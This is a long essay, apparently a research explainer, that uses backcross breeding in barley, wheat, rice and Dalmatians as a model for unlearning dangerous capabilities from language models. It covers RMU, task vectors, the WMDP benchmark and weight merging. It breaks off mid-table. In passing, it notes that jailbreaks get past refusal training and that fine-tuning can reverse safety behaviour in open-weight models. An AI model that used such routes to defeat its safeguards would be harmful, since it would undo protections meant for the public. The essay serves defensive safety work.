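# Backcross Breeding as a Model for Removing a Harmful Capability from an AI Model

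## The terms needed from breeding and from model training

Backcross breeding is a method for changing one trait of an established crop variety or animal breed while keeping its other traits. The breeder crosses the variety with another that has the wanted form of the trait, then crosses the offspring back to the original variety. The breeder repeats this second step for several generations, choosing each time which offspring to breed from. According to Walter Fehr's textbook chapter *Backcross Method*, animal breeders had used the method for many years before Harlan and Pope recommended it for cereals in 1922. Harlan and Pope had a commercially good barley with rough awns (the bristles on the ear) and wanted the same barley with smooth awns.

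Developers of AI language models would like to do something similar. A model that can explain virology to a student may also be able to help someone turn a virus into a weapon, and the developer wants to remove the weapons help and keep the teaching. Views differ on whether backcrossing, which removes one trait from a crop or breed and leaves the rest, can guide this work. One view is that the method carries over. Another is that it fails because useful and harmful capabilities share the same weights, so repetition cannot separate them. A third is that the developer does better to start from a model that never had the capability. The answer depends largely on whether a removed capability is gone or only hidden, and on whether repeated rounds of training improve a model or degrade it.

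### Genes, alleles and the backcross

The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* defines a gene as the basic unit of inheritance. Parents pass genes to their offspring, and genes contain the information that specifies physical traits. Many genes exist in more than one version, called alleles. An individual inherits two alleles of a gene, one from each parent, and is homozygous for that gene if the two are the same and heterozygous if they differ.

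In a heterozygous individual, one allele often masks the other. A dominant allele needs only one copy to show its effect, while a recessive allele needs two. By convention, a capital letter stands for the dominant allele and a small letter for the recessive one, so AA and Aa individuals look alike and only aa individuals show the recessive trait. An Aa individual is a carrier, meaning it can pass on the recessive allele without showing the trait. Geneticists therefore distinguish genotype (which alleles an individual has) from phenotype (what an observer can see). Many traits do not follow the simple ratios of a one-gene trait. Height, for instance, depends on several genes.

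Genes lie along chromosomes, threadlike structures that each contain a single long molecule of DNA. Chromosomes come in pairs, one from each parent. When an animal or plant makes egg or sperm cells, the two members of a pair swap stretches of DNA in a process called crossing over, so the chromosome passed to the next generation usually contains DNA from both. Crossing over often separates genes that are far apart on a chromosome, but genes that are close together tend to be inherited together, which geneticists call linkage. They measure the distance between genes in centimorgans. Two points one centimorgan apart have a 1% chance of being separated when an egg or sperm cell forms.

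A backcross is a cross between a hybrid offspring and one of its parents, or a line genetically like that parent. Fehr calls the two original parents the donor parent and the recurrent parent. The breeder uses the donor parent once, to supply the one trait that the recurrent parent lacks, and uses the recurrent parent again in every generation to recover its other traits. Harlan and Pope's recurrent parent was a barley of the "Manchuria" type, and their donor was a smooth-awned plant from an earlier cross. They removed rough awns by replacing them with smooth ones, while each cross back to Manchuria halved, on average, whatever else the donor had contributed.

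In the simplest backcross, a hybrid Aa is crossed with a recurrent parent AA, where *a* is a recessive allele for an unwanted trait. The hybrid passes on each allele half the time, and the recurrent parent can pass on only A.

| | Recurrent parent (AA) passes on A |
|---|---|
| Hybrid (Aa) passes on A | AA: does not show the trait, does not carry it |
| Hybrid (Aa) passes on *a* | Aa: does not show the trait, carries it |

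The two rows are equally likely, so about half the offspring are AA, about half are Aa, and none are aa. None of them shows the recessive trait, so a breeder who judged this generation by eye would approve every plant, including the Aa plants that carry the recessive allele. If two of these carriers then bred with each other, about a quarter of their offspring would be aa and show the trait.

Fehr works through the same cross with a recessive allele for disease resistance, which the breeder wants to keep. The breeder cannot tell which plants to save. The remedy is the same whether the breeder wants to keep the allele or remove it. The University of Nebraska lesson *Introduction to Backcross Breeding* explains that a recessive allele goes undetected in heterozygous plants, so the breeder has to self-pollinate those plants and look at their offspring to find it.

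### Weights, training and capability

A language model predicts what follows an input text, and its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers used in its calculations. The largest version of GPT-3, which was given a knowledge test in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), had 175 billion weights. Some developers keep the weights private and let users reach the model only through a website or programming interface. Others publish them, which makes the model "open-weight". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that publication is irreversible, since nobody can recall weights that other people have already copied.

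Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, including books, websites and all of Wikipedia. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats over the whole body of text. Engineers do not decide which weights will hold facts about chemistry and which will hold rules of grammar.

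Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. It uses the same mechanism as pretraining but starts from weights that already encode what the model learned in that earlier stage.

For the purpose of removal, a capability is something a model can do when properly prompted or trained to show it, whether or not it normally does. A model that declines to discuss nerve agents may have the same knowledge of them as one that answers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies a similar standard to models with public weights. It says assessors should measure what a well-resourced outsider could draw out of the weights by fine-tuning, as well as what the model does at release.

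That gap is the main reason for a developer to consider removal. The usual safeguard, refusal training, fine-tunes the model on examples of turning down harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but can leave the underlying knowledge intact. Users have found many "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past the refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for removal on this weakness, arguing that a successful jailbreak gains the attacker nothing if the model lacks the knowledge. If the weights are public, the attacker can fine-tune the model instead of using a jailbreak. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews research finding that safety behaviour installed by fine-tuning is shallow and that more fine-tuning easily reverses it.

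Unlike refusal, removal takes away the model's knowledge of how attacks work, which makes it less useful to people who stop them, such as hospital virologists and network defenders. Li and colleagues therefore proposed that a developer serve the reduced model to the general public and keep the model from before any removal for approved users, such as virology researchers and security professionals. Their proposal was for closed models, where the developer controls who can use each version.

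The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) sets a demanding ideal for how complete the removal should be. The model should be unable to show the unwanted behaviour even under attacks designed to extract knowledge, in unfamiliar settings such as a foreign language, or after small amounts of fine-tuning. Refusal training was not designed to meet the last condition.

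### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or capabilities. The idea began in privacy law and copyright, where someone asks for particular records to stop influencing a model. In that setting, the forget set is exactly the training data to be removed, and the retain set is the rest. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) describes the goal as a model that ideally behaves as if its developer had trained it on the retain set alone.

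A dangerous capability is harder to specify, because nobody can list every document that contributed to a model's knowledge of virology. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. In practice, the forget set is therefore a sample of text on the subject the model should lose, and the retain set is a sample of what it should keep. Li and colleagues used scientific papers from the PubMed database as their forget set for biology and passages from the code-hosting site GitHub for hacking. Their retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. These samples are incomplete, so a method has to generalise from the text it was given to the rest of the subject.

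Most methods that work by training share one general objective. The aim is to raise the model's loss on the forget set and hold it steady on the retain set. In a lightly simplified version of the notation that Xu and colleagues use, the developer looks for weights θ that make this sum small:

$$J(\theta) = \lambda_f L_f(\theta) + \lambda_r L_r(\theta) + \gamma\,\Omega(\theta, \theta_0)$$

The term $L_f$ is a removal loss, which is low when the model does badly on the forget set. The term $L_r$ is the ordinary loss on the retain set, which is low when the model still does well there. The optional term $\Omega$ grows as the new weights move away from the original weights $\theta_0$. The multipliers $\lambda_f$, $\lambda_r$ and $\gamma$ set how much each term counts, and therefore how much useful ability the model risks losing for a more thorough removal.

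Gradient ascent is the most direct way to fill in $L_f$. It negates the ordinary training loss on the forget set, so each step makes the forget-set text less probable. It has no natural stopping point, and according to *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), it can keep lowering those probabilities until the damage spreads well beyond the forget set. Practitioners therefore usually pair it with a retain term.

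Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It targets the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from a text and passes to the next layer, rather than its output probabilities. On forget-set text, RMU pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards a random direction, fixed at the start, and makes them abnormally large, which is meant to make them useless to later layers. On retain-set text, it penalises any drift from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. It changes the weights of only the chosen layer and the two before it. RMU remains a common point of comparison. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), for example, uses it as a main baseline.

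Subtracting a task vector needs no removal loss at all. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on a task and then subtract the old weights from the new ones, number by number. The difference, τ, is the task vector. Adding it to the pretrained model gives the fine-tuned model back. To forget the task, the developer goes the other way:

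$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} - \lambda\tau$$

Researchers choose the scaling factor λ by testing values on held-out data. To make the language model GPT-2 less toxic, for example, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. Oddly, using this method to remove a dangerous capability requires first building a model that is better at it.

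### The two benchmarks

A developer needs one measure of what the model has lost and another of what it has kept to judge any of these methods. Unlearning researchers have largely settled on two multiple-choice tests. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, WMDP, measures the knowledge the model should lose. It consists of 3,668 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, each checked by at least two experts from different organisations. Publishing questions about how to make a weapon would help weapon makers, so Li and colleagues wrote proxy questions about the precursors of the dangerous material, its components, or topics close to it. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks what a malicious user would need. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because a model may know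 the separate facts but be unable to put the steps together.

The usual test of what the model has kept is Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, to measure how much a model had learned in pretraining. They estimated that experts would score roughly 90%, while people without special training, recruited online, scored 34.5%. The test is old for the field but still in use; *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses MMLU answers from 4,272 models.

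If a developer removed hazardous biology cleanly, the WMDP score would fall to around 25% and the MMLU score would stay the same. But MMLU averages over 57 subjects, including virology and computer security, which are closely related to the material WMDP covers. A model could lose most of its legitimate knowledge of those two subjects while its overall MMLU score barely changed.

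## How breeders remove a trait and recover everything else

Plant breeders, like a developer relying on MMLU, have to keep many qualities they cannot test one by one. In *The Use and Value of Back-Crosses in Small-Grain Breeding* (1922), Harlan and Pope gave this as the main reason for backcrossing cereals.

Harlan had been trying to breed a smooth-awned barley since 1911. Rough awns are a nuisance at harvest and in the straw that farmers feed to livestock, but the smooth-awned barleys available for crossing yielded less than the American varieties. Harlan crossed the two kinds and, as was usual at the time, let the hybrids pollinate themselves, grew many of their offspring and picked the best. In Oregon this produced a smooth-awned barley that yielded as well as its commercial parent. In Minnesota, none of the smooth-awned offspring of the Manchuria variety matched their Manchuria parent.

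Harlan and Pope suspected that all these plants carried hidden inherited weaknesses. Plant pathologists had already distinguished 37 forms of stem rust, a fungal disease, largely by how different strains of wheat reacted to them. Wheats that look alike must therefore differ in many inherited ways that do not show in a healthy plant, and barleys probably do too. Breeders were working with "characters we cannot see and whose numbers we do not know".

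Suppose Manchuria is better than the smooth-awned parent in only 20 such characters, each inherited independently. A line descended from the hybrid by self-pollination ends up with Manchuria's version of any one character half the time. The chance that it has all 20 is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, and only half of such lines would also have smooth awns. These odds apply to a line that has self-pollinated until its two copies of every gene are identical. They are worse in the second generation, where breeders usually made their choice, because a plant has two copies of Manchuria's allele for any one character only a quarter of the time. The chance for all 20 is then about 1 in 1.1 trillion, and no breeder could grow that many plants or recognise the right one among them.

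In 1920 Harlan decided to cross back to Manchuria instead, using a smooth-awned donor plant that already had some Manchuria ancestry. After one backcross and a round of self-pollination, the barley looked more like Manchuria than anything from the earlier crosses had. Harlan and Pope admitted that the project was not far enough along to be a satisfactory example, so their case in 1922 rested mostly on arithmetic.

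### The halving rule

Take any locus (the place of a gene on its chromosome) where the two original parents have different alleles. Every plant from the first cross is heterozygous there. As in the cross of Aa with AA, only half the offspring of the first backcross are heterozygous. The next backcross halves that fraction again, so after *t* backcrosses it is (1/2)^t. A heterozygous plant has one donor allele out of two, which makes the donor's average share of the alleles half as large. The recurrent parent's average share is the rest:

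$$R_t = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t+1}$$

Fehr's *Backcross Method* takes a related formula from R. W. Allard's 1960 textbook. The chance that a plant is "clean", meaning that it has no donor alleles at any of *n* independent loci, is (1 − (1/2)^t)^n. The last column below applies this formula to Harlan and Pope's 20 characters.

| Backcrosses (*t*) | Average recurrent share | Chance that a given locus still has a donor allele | Chance that a plant is clean at all 20 loci |
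|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 25% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 12.5% | 7% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 6.3% | 28% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 3.1% | 53% |
| 6 | 99.2% | 1.6% | 73% |

Harlan and Pope overestimated how many plants would have no donor alleles at the 20 loci after five backcrosses. They expected 108 plants in 128, or 84%, to have none, and the other 20 plants to have a donor allele at just one locus. They correctly put the donor's share at 1/64, but gave each locus only a 1 in 128 chance of differing from Manchuria. A donor share of 1/64 means that 1 locus in 32 is heterozygous, because half the alleles at a heterozygous locus are Manchuria's. The proportion of plants with no donor alleles is therefore (31/32)²⁰, or about 53%. Another 34% have a donor allele at one locus, and 13% have them at two or more.

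The mistake does not damage the argument. A breeder who picks a plant at random after five backcrosses has a better than even chance of getting all 20 characters, compared with one in a million or worse with the older method. The breeder also does not need to know what the 20 characters are, because Manchuria has them all and crossing to it restores them.

The recurrent shares in the table are averages, and individual plants vary around them, especially in the early generations. Breeders can use this variation by growing more plants than the minimum needed to find the wanted gene, as *Backcross Method* recommends. Out of 40 backcross plants, for example, about 15 or more should have the gene, and the breeder can breed from those that most resemble the recurrent parent.

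### Linkage drag

The halving rule assumes that each gene is inherited independently of the one the breeder is selecting. Harlan and Pope recognised that this was unrealistic, because some of the donor's bad characters probably lay close to the gene for smooth awns. They expected this to limit what any breeding method could achieve. In every generation the breeder keeps only plants with the donor's allele at the selected gene, and the DNA beside that gene comes with it until a crossover separates them. The unwanted donor genes that remain as a result are called linkage drag.

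A short calculation shows how much remains. Meiosis is the cell division in which crossing over happens. A Morgan is 100 centimorgans, the length of chromosome that has one crossover per meiosis on average. If crossovers fall at random, a stretch of *x* Morgans next to the selected gene comes through one meiosis uncut with probability $e^{-x}$, and through *t* of them with probability $e^{-tx}$. Adding up these probabilities over every distance gives the average length of donor DNA still attached on that side:

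$$\int_0^\infty e^{-tx}\,dx = \frac{1}{t}\ \text{Morgan}$$

Each backcross involves one meiosis in the hybrid parent, so after six backcrosses an average of 1/6 Morgan, or about 17 centimorgans, of donor DNA remains on each side of the gene. The ends of the chromosome lower this figure slightly. For a gene in the middle of a 100-centimorgan chromosome, the two sides together average about 32 centimorgans, so almost a third of that chromosome still comes from the donor. At loci on the other chromosomes, the recurrent parent's average share is by then above 99%. Six more backcrosses would only halve the attached segment, but would cut unlinked donor DNA by another factor of 64.

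*Backcross Method* gives Allard's formula for the chance of losing a bad gene near the wanted one. If a single meiosis separates the two genes with probability *p*, the chance of losing the bad one after *m* backcrosses and a final self-pollination is 1 − (1 − p)^(m+1). With five backcrosses, that chance is 47% when *p* is 10% and 6% when *p* is 1%. Self-pollination alone gives 10% and 1%. Backcrossing does better because a crossover is useful only in a plant that is heterozygous for both genes. Every backcross produces such plants again, while self-pollination steadily reduces their number.

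The stretch of donor DNA around a gene can be longer than these averages. *Rapid and Targeted Introgression of Genes into Popular Wheat Cultivars* (Randhawa, Mutti and colleagues, 2009) cites a tomato line that still had 51 centimorgans of donor DNA around the gene *Tm-2* after 11 backcrosses. The formula predicts about 18, counting both sides of the gene.

### When the wanted allele is recessive

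Smooth awns are recessive, so Harlan and Pope could not tell by eye which plants from their first backcross were carriers. They had to add a generation of self-pollination and pick a smooth-awned plant from it before crossing to Manchuria again.

*Introduction to Backcross Breeding* describes Allard's scheme for minimizing these extra generations. The breeder makes six backcrosses, with self-pollination after the first, third, fifth and sixth. The breeder can safely skip self-pollination after the second and fourth because the previous round yields plants with two copies of the recessive allele. Crossing one of these to the recurrent parent produces only carriers, so the breeder can backcross again without a test. Only half the plants in the next generation are carriers, so the breeder has to identify them.

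Breeders can also save time by doing more work. In one of the schedules in *Backcross Method*, the breeder self-pollinates each plant and crosses it to the recurrent parent in the same season. The following season, the self-pollinated seed shows which plants were carriers, and the breeder throws away the backcross seed from the others. To be 99% sure of seeing at least two plants with the recessive trait, the breeder grows 24 self-pollinated offspring from each plant under test. With four backcrosses, this schedule reaches field evaluation in the eighth season, the same as for a dominant allele. A schedule that tests in separate seasons reaches it in the twelfth.

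### Selecting with DNA markers

A DNA marker is a short piece of DNA that sits at a known place on a chromosome and differs between the two parents. A laboratory can read markers from a piece of leaf, so the breeder can see which parent each part of a plant's genome came from. *Marker-assisted backcrossing* (Hasan, Rafii and colleagues, 2015) divides selection with markers into three levels.

In foreground selection, the breeder keeps seedlings that have the donor's version of a marker in or very near the wanted gene. This is most useful when the trait is slow or expensive to observe, or appears only in adult plants.

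Recombinant selection reduces linkage drag. The breeder looks for plants that have the wanted gene but the recurrent parent's version of a marker close beside it, which means a crossover has shortened the donor segment. Randhawa and colleagues estimate that, with markers one centimorgan away on each side, only about 1 plant in 10,000 has crossovers on both sides in a single generation, so they recommend selecting for one crossover per generation. In the first backcross, about 1 plant in 50 has a crossover on one side or the other. In the second, about 1 in 100 of that plant's offspring has one on the remaining side.

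In background selection, the breeder checks markers across the rest of the genome and keeps the plants with the largest share of the recurrent parent's genome. Hasan and colleagues reproduce estimates that markers raise the expected share from 87.5% to 92.2% after two backcrosses, and from 93.7% to 98% after three. Computer simulations have helped breeders plan the order of work, and according to *Bridging tradition and innovation*, a review of such simulations, background selection is generally more effective after foreground selection.

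Randhawa and colleagues tested all three levels in wheat. Their recurrent parent was Zak, a good spring wheat from the Pacific Northwest that is very susceptible to stripe rust. The donor parent had *Yr15*, a dominant resistance gene originally from a wild relative of wheat. They infected 1,131 first-backcross seedlings with rust, and 156 were resistant, far fewer than the expected half. A marker on one side of *Yr15* showed that 12 of the resistant seedlings had a useful crossover. They checked 28 more markers on the same chromosome, 1B, and chose four plants as parents for the second backcross.

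That backcross gave 1,056 seedlings, of which 204 were resistant and five had a crossover on the other side of the gene. The researchers read markers across the whole genome only for these five. The best plant already matched Zak at 188 of 205 markers and was heterozygous at the rest. Two rounds of self-pollination and further selection produced a line that matched Zak at 243 of 251 markers, or 97%.

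For comparison, the researchers used a line that breeders had developed from the same two parents over four backcrosses, choosing plants by their appearance and rust resistance.

| | Two backcrosses, with markers | Four backcrosses, without markers | Zak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zak's share of the genome | 97% | 82% | 100% |
| Zak's share of chromosome 1B | 96.5% | 21% | 100% |
| Zak's share of the other chromosomes | 97.1% | 90% | 100% |
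| Average yield at 17 sites (bushels per acre) | 51.0 | 50.3 | 51.7 |

The halving rule predicts 96.9% recovery after four backcrosses, but the line bred without markers reached only 82%. Most of its chromosome 1B still came from the donor, and recovery was poor on the other chromosomes too. The comparison involves only one line of each kind, so chance may account for part of the gap. A breeder might have learned little about the remaining donor DNA from field trials, because the line's average yield was within 3% of Zak's. A larger difference appeared only at the wetter sites where farmers usually grow Zak. There, the line bred with markers yielded 9% more than the line bred without them and 4% more than Zak.

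*Pseudo-backcrossing design for rapidly pyramiding multiple traits into a preferential rice variety* (Ruengphayak, Chaichumpoo and colleagues, 2015) describes a Thai programme to add flood tolerance and resistance to several pests and diseases to a variety called PinK3, the recurrent parent. The breeders crossed four donors to PinK3 and backcrossed each hybrid once. They then stopped going back to PinK3 and crossed the four resulting lines with one another to combine the wanted genes. They used markers to select for those genes but not for the rest of PinK3's genome.

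PinK3's average share of the genome was 80% in lines from the single backcross and 77% at the end. The researchers attribute the failure to increase it to the lack of background selection. The choice of parents is at least as important, because crossing two plants that are each about 80% PinK3 produces offspring that average about 80% PinK3. The donor's share halves only when the other parent has no donor DNA. The finished lines gained the new resistances but yielded 7% to 26% less than PinK3.

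### The Dalmatian–Pointer project

In the Dalmatian backcross, the recurrent parent itself carries the unwanted allele. This is closer to an AI developer's problem, because the developer's original model has both the useful capabilities and the harmful one.

Most dogs convert uric acid into allantoin, which dissolves easily. Dalmatians excrete large amounts of uric acid, which can form stones that block the urinary tract. The cause is a recessive allele, and every Dalmatian tested had two copies, so breeders could not remove it by choosing among Dalmatians. *The Dalmatian/Pointer Backcross Project* (Powell, 2011) describes how Robert Schaible, a geneticist and Dalmatian breeder, set out in 1973 to bring in the normal allele from another breed. He crossed a Dalmatian with a Pointer and then backcrossed to Dalmatians for five generations.

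In the table below, *u* stands for the unwanted allele and U for the normal one.

| Step | Parents | Puppies |
|---|---|---|
| First cross | Pointer (UU) × Dalmatian (uu) | All Uu, with low uric acid |
| Every backcross | Selected dog (Uu) × Dalmatian (uu) | Half Uu, with low uric acid; half uu, with high uric acid |
| Final cross | Uu × Uu | One quarter UU, half Uu, one quarter uu |

A Dalmatian parent can pass on only *u*, so every backcross puppy receives at least one copy. The other parent passes on U half the time, and the puppies that receive it are healthy. Kinship's *DNA Test Helps Dalmatians* likewise reports that about half of each such litter has low uric acid and half has high.

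Without selection, the normal allele would disappear at the same rate as the rest of the Pointer's genes. After five backcrosses, only 1 puppy in 32 would still have it. The crosses that restore the Dalmatian's build and coat also restore its disease, so the breeder has to select against the disease in every litter. If every dog kept for breeding in one generation is uu, the line loses the normal allele, and further crosses to Dalmatians cannot bring it back.

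Schaible could select reliably because the unwanted allele is recessive. One copy of U is enough for low uric acid, so a urine test shows which puppies carry U. *Mutations in the SLC2A9 Gene Cause Hyperuricosuria and Hyperuricemia in the Dog* (Bannasch, Safra and colleagues, 2008) reports the ratio of uric acid to creatinine, another waste product, in 28 dogs from the backcross family. The ratio was 0.23 to 0.47 in the low group and 1.2 to 4.0 in the high group.

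Even perfect selection doesn't remove the disease allele, because every healthy dog from a backcross is Uu. Only a cross between two of these dogs can produce puppies without the allele, and the urine test, unlike a genetic test, could not distinguish a UU puppy from a Uu one. To find out, breeders had to raise several puppies and breed from them, which Powell says deterred most breeders.

Bannasch and colleagues solved this by finding the gene, partly using dogs from the backcrosses. They compared the positions of crossovers in dogs with and without high uric acid, which narrowed the search to a stretch of chromosome 3 with 19 candidate genes. Since all Dalmatians have the disease allele, they then looked within that stretch for a region identical in every Dalmatian, which left four genes. One of them, *SLC2A9*, had a mutation that changes a single amino acid in a protein that transports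 uric acid. All 247 Dalmatians they tested had two copies of the mutation. None of 378 dogs from 58 other breeds had it, although the researchers did find it in Bulldogs and Black Russian Terriers that had formed stones. UC Davis, where Bannasch worked, pointed out that these two breeds do not need an outside cross, because some of their dogs have the normal allele.

Linkage probably explains how the mutation spread through the whole Dalmatian breed. The mutation lies close to a gene that affects spot size, so breeders who chose dogs with distinctive spots probably selected the mutation too. *R-locus for roaned coat is associated with a tandem duplication* reports that the nearby marker with the largest difference between Dalmatians and dogs with roan coats is 2.9 million DNA letters from the mutation. The same linkage makes the backcross harder. Dogs with the Pointer's normal allele tend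 to have smaller spots, presumably because they also inherited the Pointer DNA beside it. According to Kinship, the spots still fall within the breed standard.

After 1980, the main obstacle was the American Kennel Club. It accepted two of Schaible's dogs but stopped registering their relatives in 1981, after other Dalmatian breeders objected. According to Canine Chronicle's *It's All About the Spots*, members of the Dalmatian Club of America voted against registration in 1984, and the hold lasted until 2011. Powell credits the discovery of the mutation with reopening the question of registration, because a DNA test could now distinguish UU dogs from Uu dogs without breeding them.

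The breed club voted 55% to 45% in favour in 2011, according to the American Kennel Club's board minutes (2011), though Powell describes the result as a strong majority. The American Kennel Club's board then voted unanimously to develop a registration procedure, with a letter in each dog's registration number so that breeders would know its ancestry.

The resulting rules, in the American Kennel Club's *Board Policy Manual*, treat ancestry and the gene separately. To enter the registry directly, a descendant of the project needed a DNA test showing at least one normal copy of *SLC2A9*. A descendant with only the mutated gene could still be registered as part of a litter from registered parents, and its registration number would have the same "NY" prefix as its healthy relatives. A buyer can therefore tell from the prefix that a dog comes from the project, but needs the DNA test to know whether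 it inherited a normal copy of the gene.

By 2008, UC Davis described the backcrossed dogs as about 99% Dalmatian and 1% Pointer, roughly what the halving rule predicts after six backcrosses. The normal allele persisted because breeders selected for it in each generation.

### What a successful programme needs

Backcrossing depends first on inheritance in discrete units. An allele passes to the offspring whole or not at all, so a hybrid can pass on the donor's trait undiluted. Harlan and Pope checked this in their barley and found that the smooth-awned plant they picked in 1922 had awns as smooth as those of the donor they had used in 1920. However, according to the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *General Considerations*, other genes in the recurrent parent often weaken the transferred trait, so the breeder should choose a donor that shows it especially strongly.

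Recombination is also necessary, because without crossovers the wanted gene would never separate from its neighbours. Its rate varies greatly along a chromosome. In the gene-rich regions of wheat that Randhawa and colleagues list, one centimorgan corresponds to between about 150,000 and nearly 22 million DNA letters. The same effort can therefore remove almost all the linkage drag around one gene and leave a great deal around another. If a single gene causes both the good and bad effects, which is called pleiotropy, crossing cannot separate them.

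The trait should also depend on few genes. According to tables in *Backcross Method*, a breeder needs seven backcross plants to be 99% sure of finding at least one with the wanted gene. For four genes at once, the number rises to 72, because only 1 plant in 16 inherits all four. Transferring each gene in a separate programme takes only 28 plants in total, and the breeder can combine the genes afterwards. Traits governed by many genes are harder still to transfer, since each gene has only a small effect and the breeder may not know how many there are.

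Breeders need a test in every generation that reliably separates plants with the trait from plants without it. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln contrasts wheat awns, which anyone can see, with the strength of the dough made from the wheat's flour. Dough strength depends on many genes and on growing conditions, so a good result may come from the weather.

The last requirement is a recurrent parent worth recovering. *Backcross Method* warns that the finished variety will be no better than the recurrent parent except in the transferred trait, so any other faults will remain. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln estimates that the work takes five to seven years, and by then other breeders may have released something better. It therefore advises choosing a variety that has stayed important for many years despite newer ones meant to replace it.

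## The case for carrying the method over

A developer who wants to remove a capability already has a recurrent parent worth recovering. The original model cost a great deal to train, does many things well and is still on file, exactly as it was before any removal. In its strongest version, the proposal to backcross has four steps:

1. Remove the harmful capability bluntly, accepting damage that would be intolerable in a finished model.
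2. Bring back the original weights in places where the removal did needless damage.
3. Test the result for the harmful capability and for the useful ones.
4. Keep the best result and repeat, stopping when any further restoration brings the harmful capability back.

In ordinary unlearning, the retain set protects only what its examples cover, and nobody can write examples of everything useful that a model does. The original weights contain all of it, so copying from them could restore abilities that the developer never listed or tested. Harlan and Pope saw the same advantage in barley, where crossing to Manchuria restored characters that the breeders could not see.

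No published experiment appears to have backcrossed language models to remove a capability. The case for carrying the method over rests on how well the parts of backcross breeding correspond to parts of the procedure for models, and on experiments that each cover some of that procedure.

### Two choices of recurrent parent

The developer could return each time to either the original model or a filtered model, and the choice changes what every other part of the comparison means.

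| In breeding | Original model as recurrent parent | Filtered model as recurrent parent |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent parent | The original model, including its harmful capability | A model that never had the harmful capability |
| Donor parent | A bluntly unlearned copy of the original model | The original model, which has a useful ability that the filtered model lacks |
| Trait to transfer | Absence of the harmful capability | The useful ability |
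| What each return to the recurrent parent restores | Useful abilities and, without selection, the harmful capability | The filtered model's other abilities |
| Linkage drag | Needless damage that stays with the removal | Harmful knowledge that comes with the useful ability |
| What the developer must test for in each round | The harmful capability is still absent | The useful ability is still present, and nothing harmful came with it |
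| Closest breeding case | The Dalmatian backcross | Smooth awns in Manchuria barley |

If the original model is the recurrent parent, one careless round can bring the harmful capability back, just as one careless cross could have undone Schaible's work with his dogs. A filtered model is a safer recurrent parent because it has no harmful capability to pass on.

However, a filtered model may be hard to cross with the original. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), which adapts models to languages with little online text, explains that developers can combine models weight by weight when the models share a starting point, because their weights still line up. A filtered model trained from scratch does not share a starting point with the original. The two may store similar knowledge in different places, so averaging their weights could produce nonsense. Techniques for realigning such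 models exist, but an unlearned copy of the original does not need them.

### Backcrossing after mutagenesis

Unlike the Pointer, which was a healthy dog of another breed, an unlearned copy is a damaged version of the recurrent parent. Breeders deal with damaged versions of their own varieties whenever they use mutagenesis.

A breeder who wants a trait that no available variety has can treat seed with a chemical such as ethyl methanesulfonate (EMS), which changes single letters of DNA at random. The breeder then searches the descendants of the treated plants for one with the trait. That plant usually has hundreds of other mutations, most of them invisible and some harmful. To clear them, the breeder backcrosses to the untreated variety. By the halving rule, a line that starts with 500 unlinked background mutations has about 16 left, on average, after the first cross and five backcrosses.

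In *MutMap Accelerates Breeding of a Salt-Tolerant Rice Cultivar*, Takagi and colleagues (2015) treated a Japanese rice variety called Hitomebore with the mutagen EMS and found a line that tolerated salt because a mutation had disabled a single gene. They crossed it to ordinary Hitomebore and pooled DNA from the salt-tolerant grandchildren. Sequencing the pool identified the mutation responsible, because it was in essentially every copy of the DNA, while unlinked mutations were in only about half. The new variety, Kaijin, differed from Hitomebore at only 201 DNA letters and yielded as much as Hitomebore in normal fields.

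This closely resembles the AI proposal. In both, the wanted change is a loss of function that arrives with many unwanted changes, and the undamaged parent is available to replace them. But EMS mutations fall at random, so the wanted one rarely depends on the others. Unlearning adjusts many weights together to achieve one result, and the removal may work only when those adjustments are combined.

### Whether original weights bring back lost abilities

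Developers already mix original weights into altered models when they teach a model a new language. Zamir and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights on Chichewa, a language of Malawi. Its Chichewa improved greatly, but it became worse at many other languages. They then averaged it with the standard Gemma 3, which descends from the same pretrained model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{standard}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{Chichewa}}$$

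Here λ is the share given to the Chichewa model. As they raised it from zero, the average Chichewa score rose from 36.9 to a peak of 51.7 at λ = 0.7. The English score was highest at λ = 0.3. They chose λ = 0.6, which gave the best average of the two languages, and the merged model recovered nearly all of its ability in the other languages.

Merging also recovered much of what the Chichewa training had done to the model's behaviour on English tests of bias and toxicity.

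| Test | Standard Gemma 3 | Chichewa model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, social bias (higher is better) | 59.34 | 48.66 | 54.25 |
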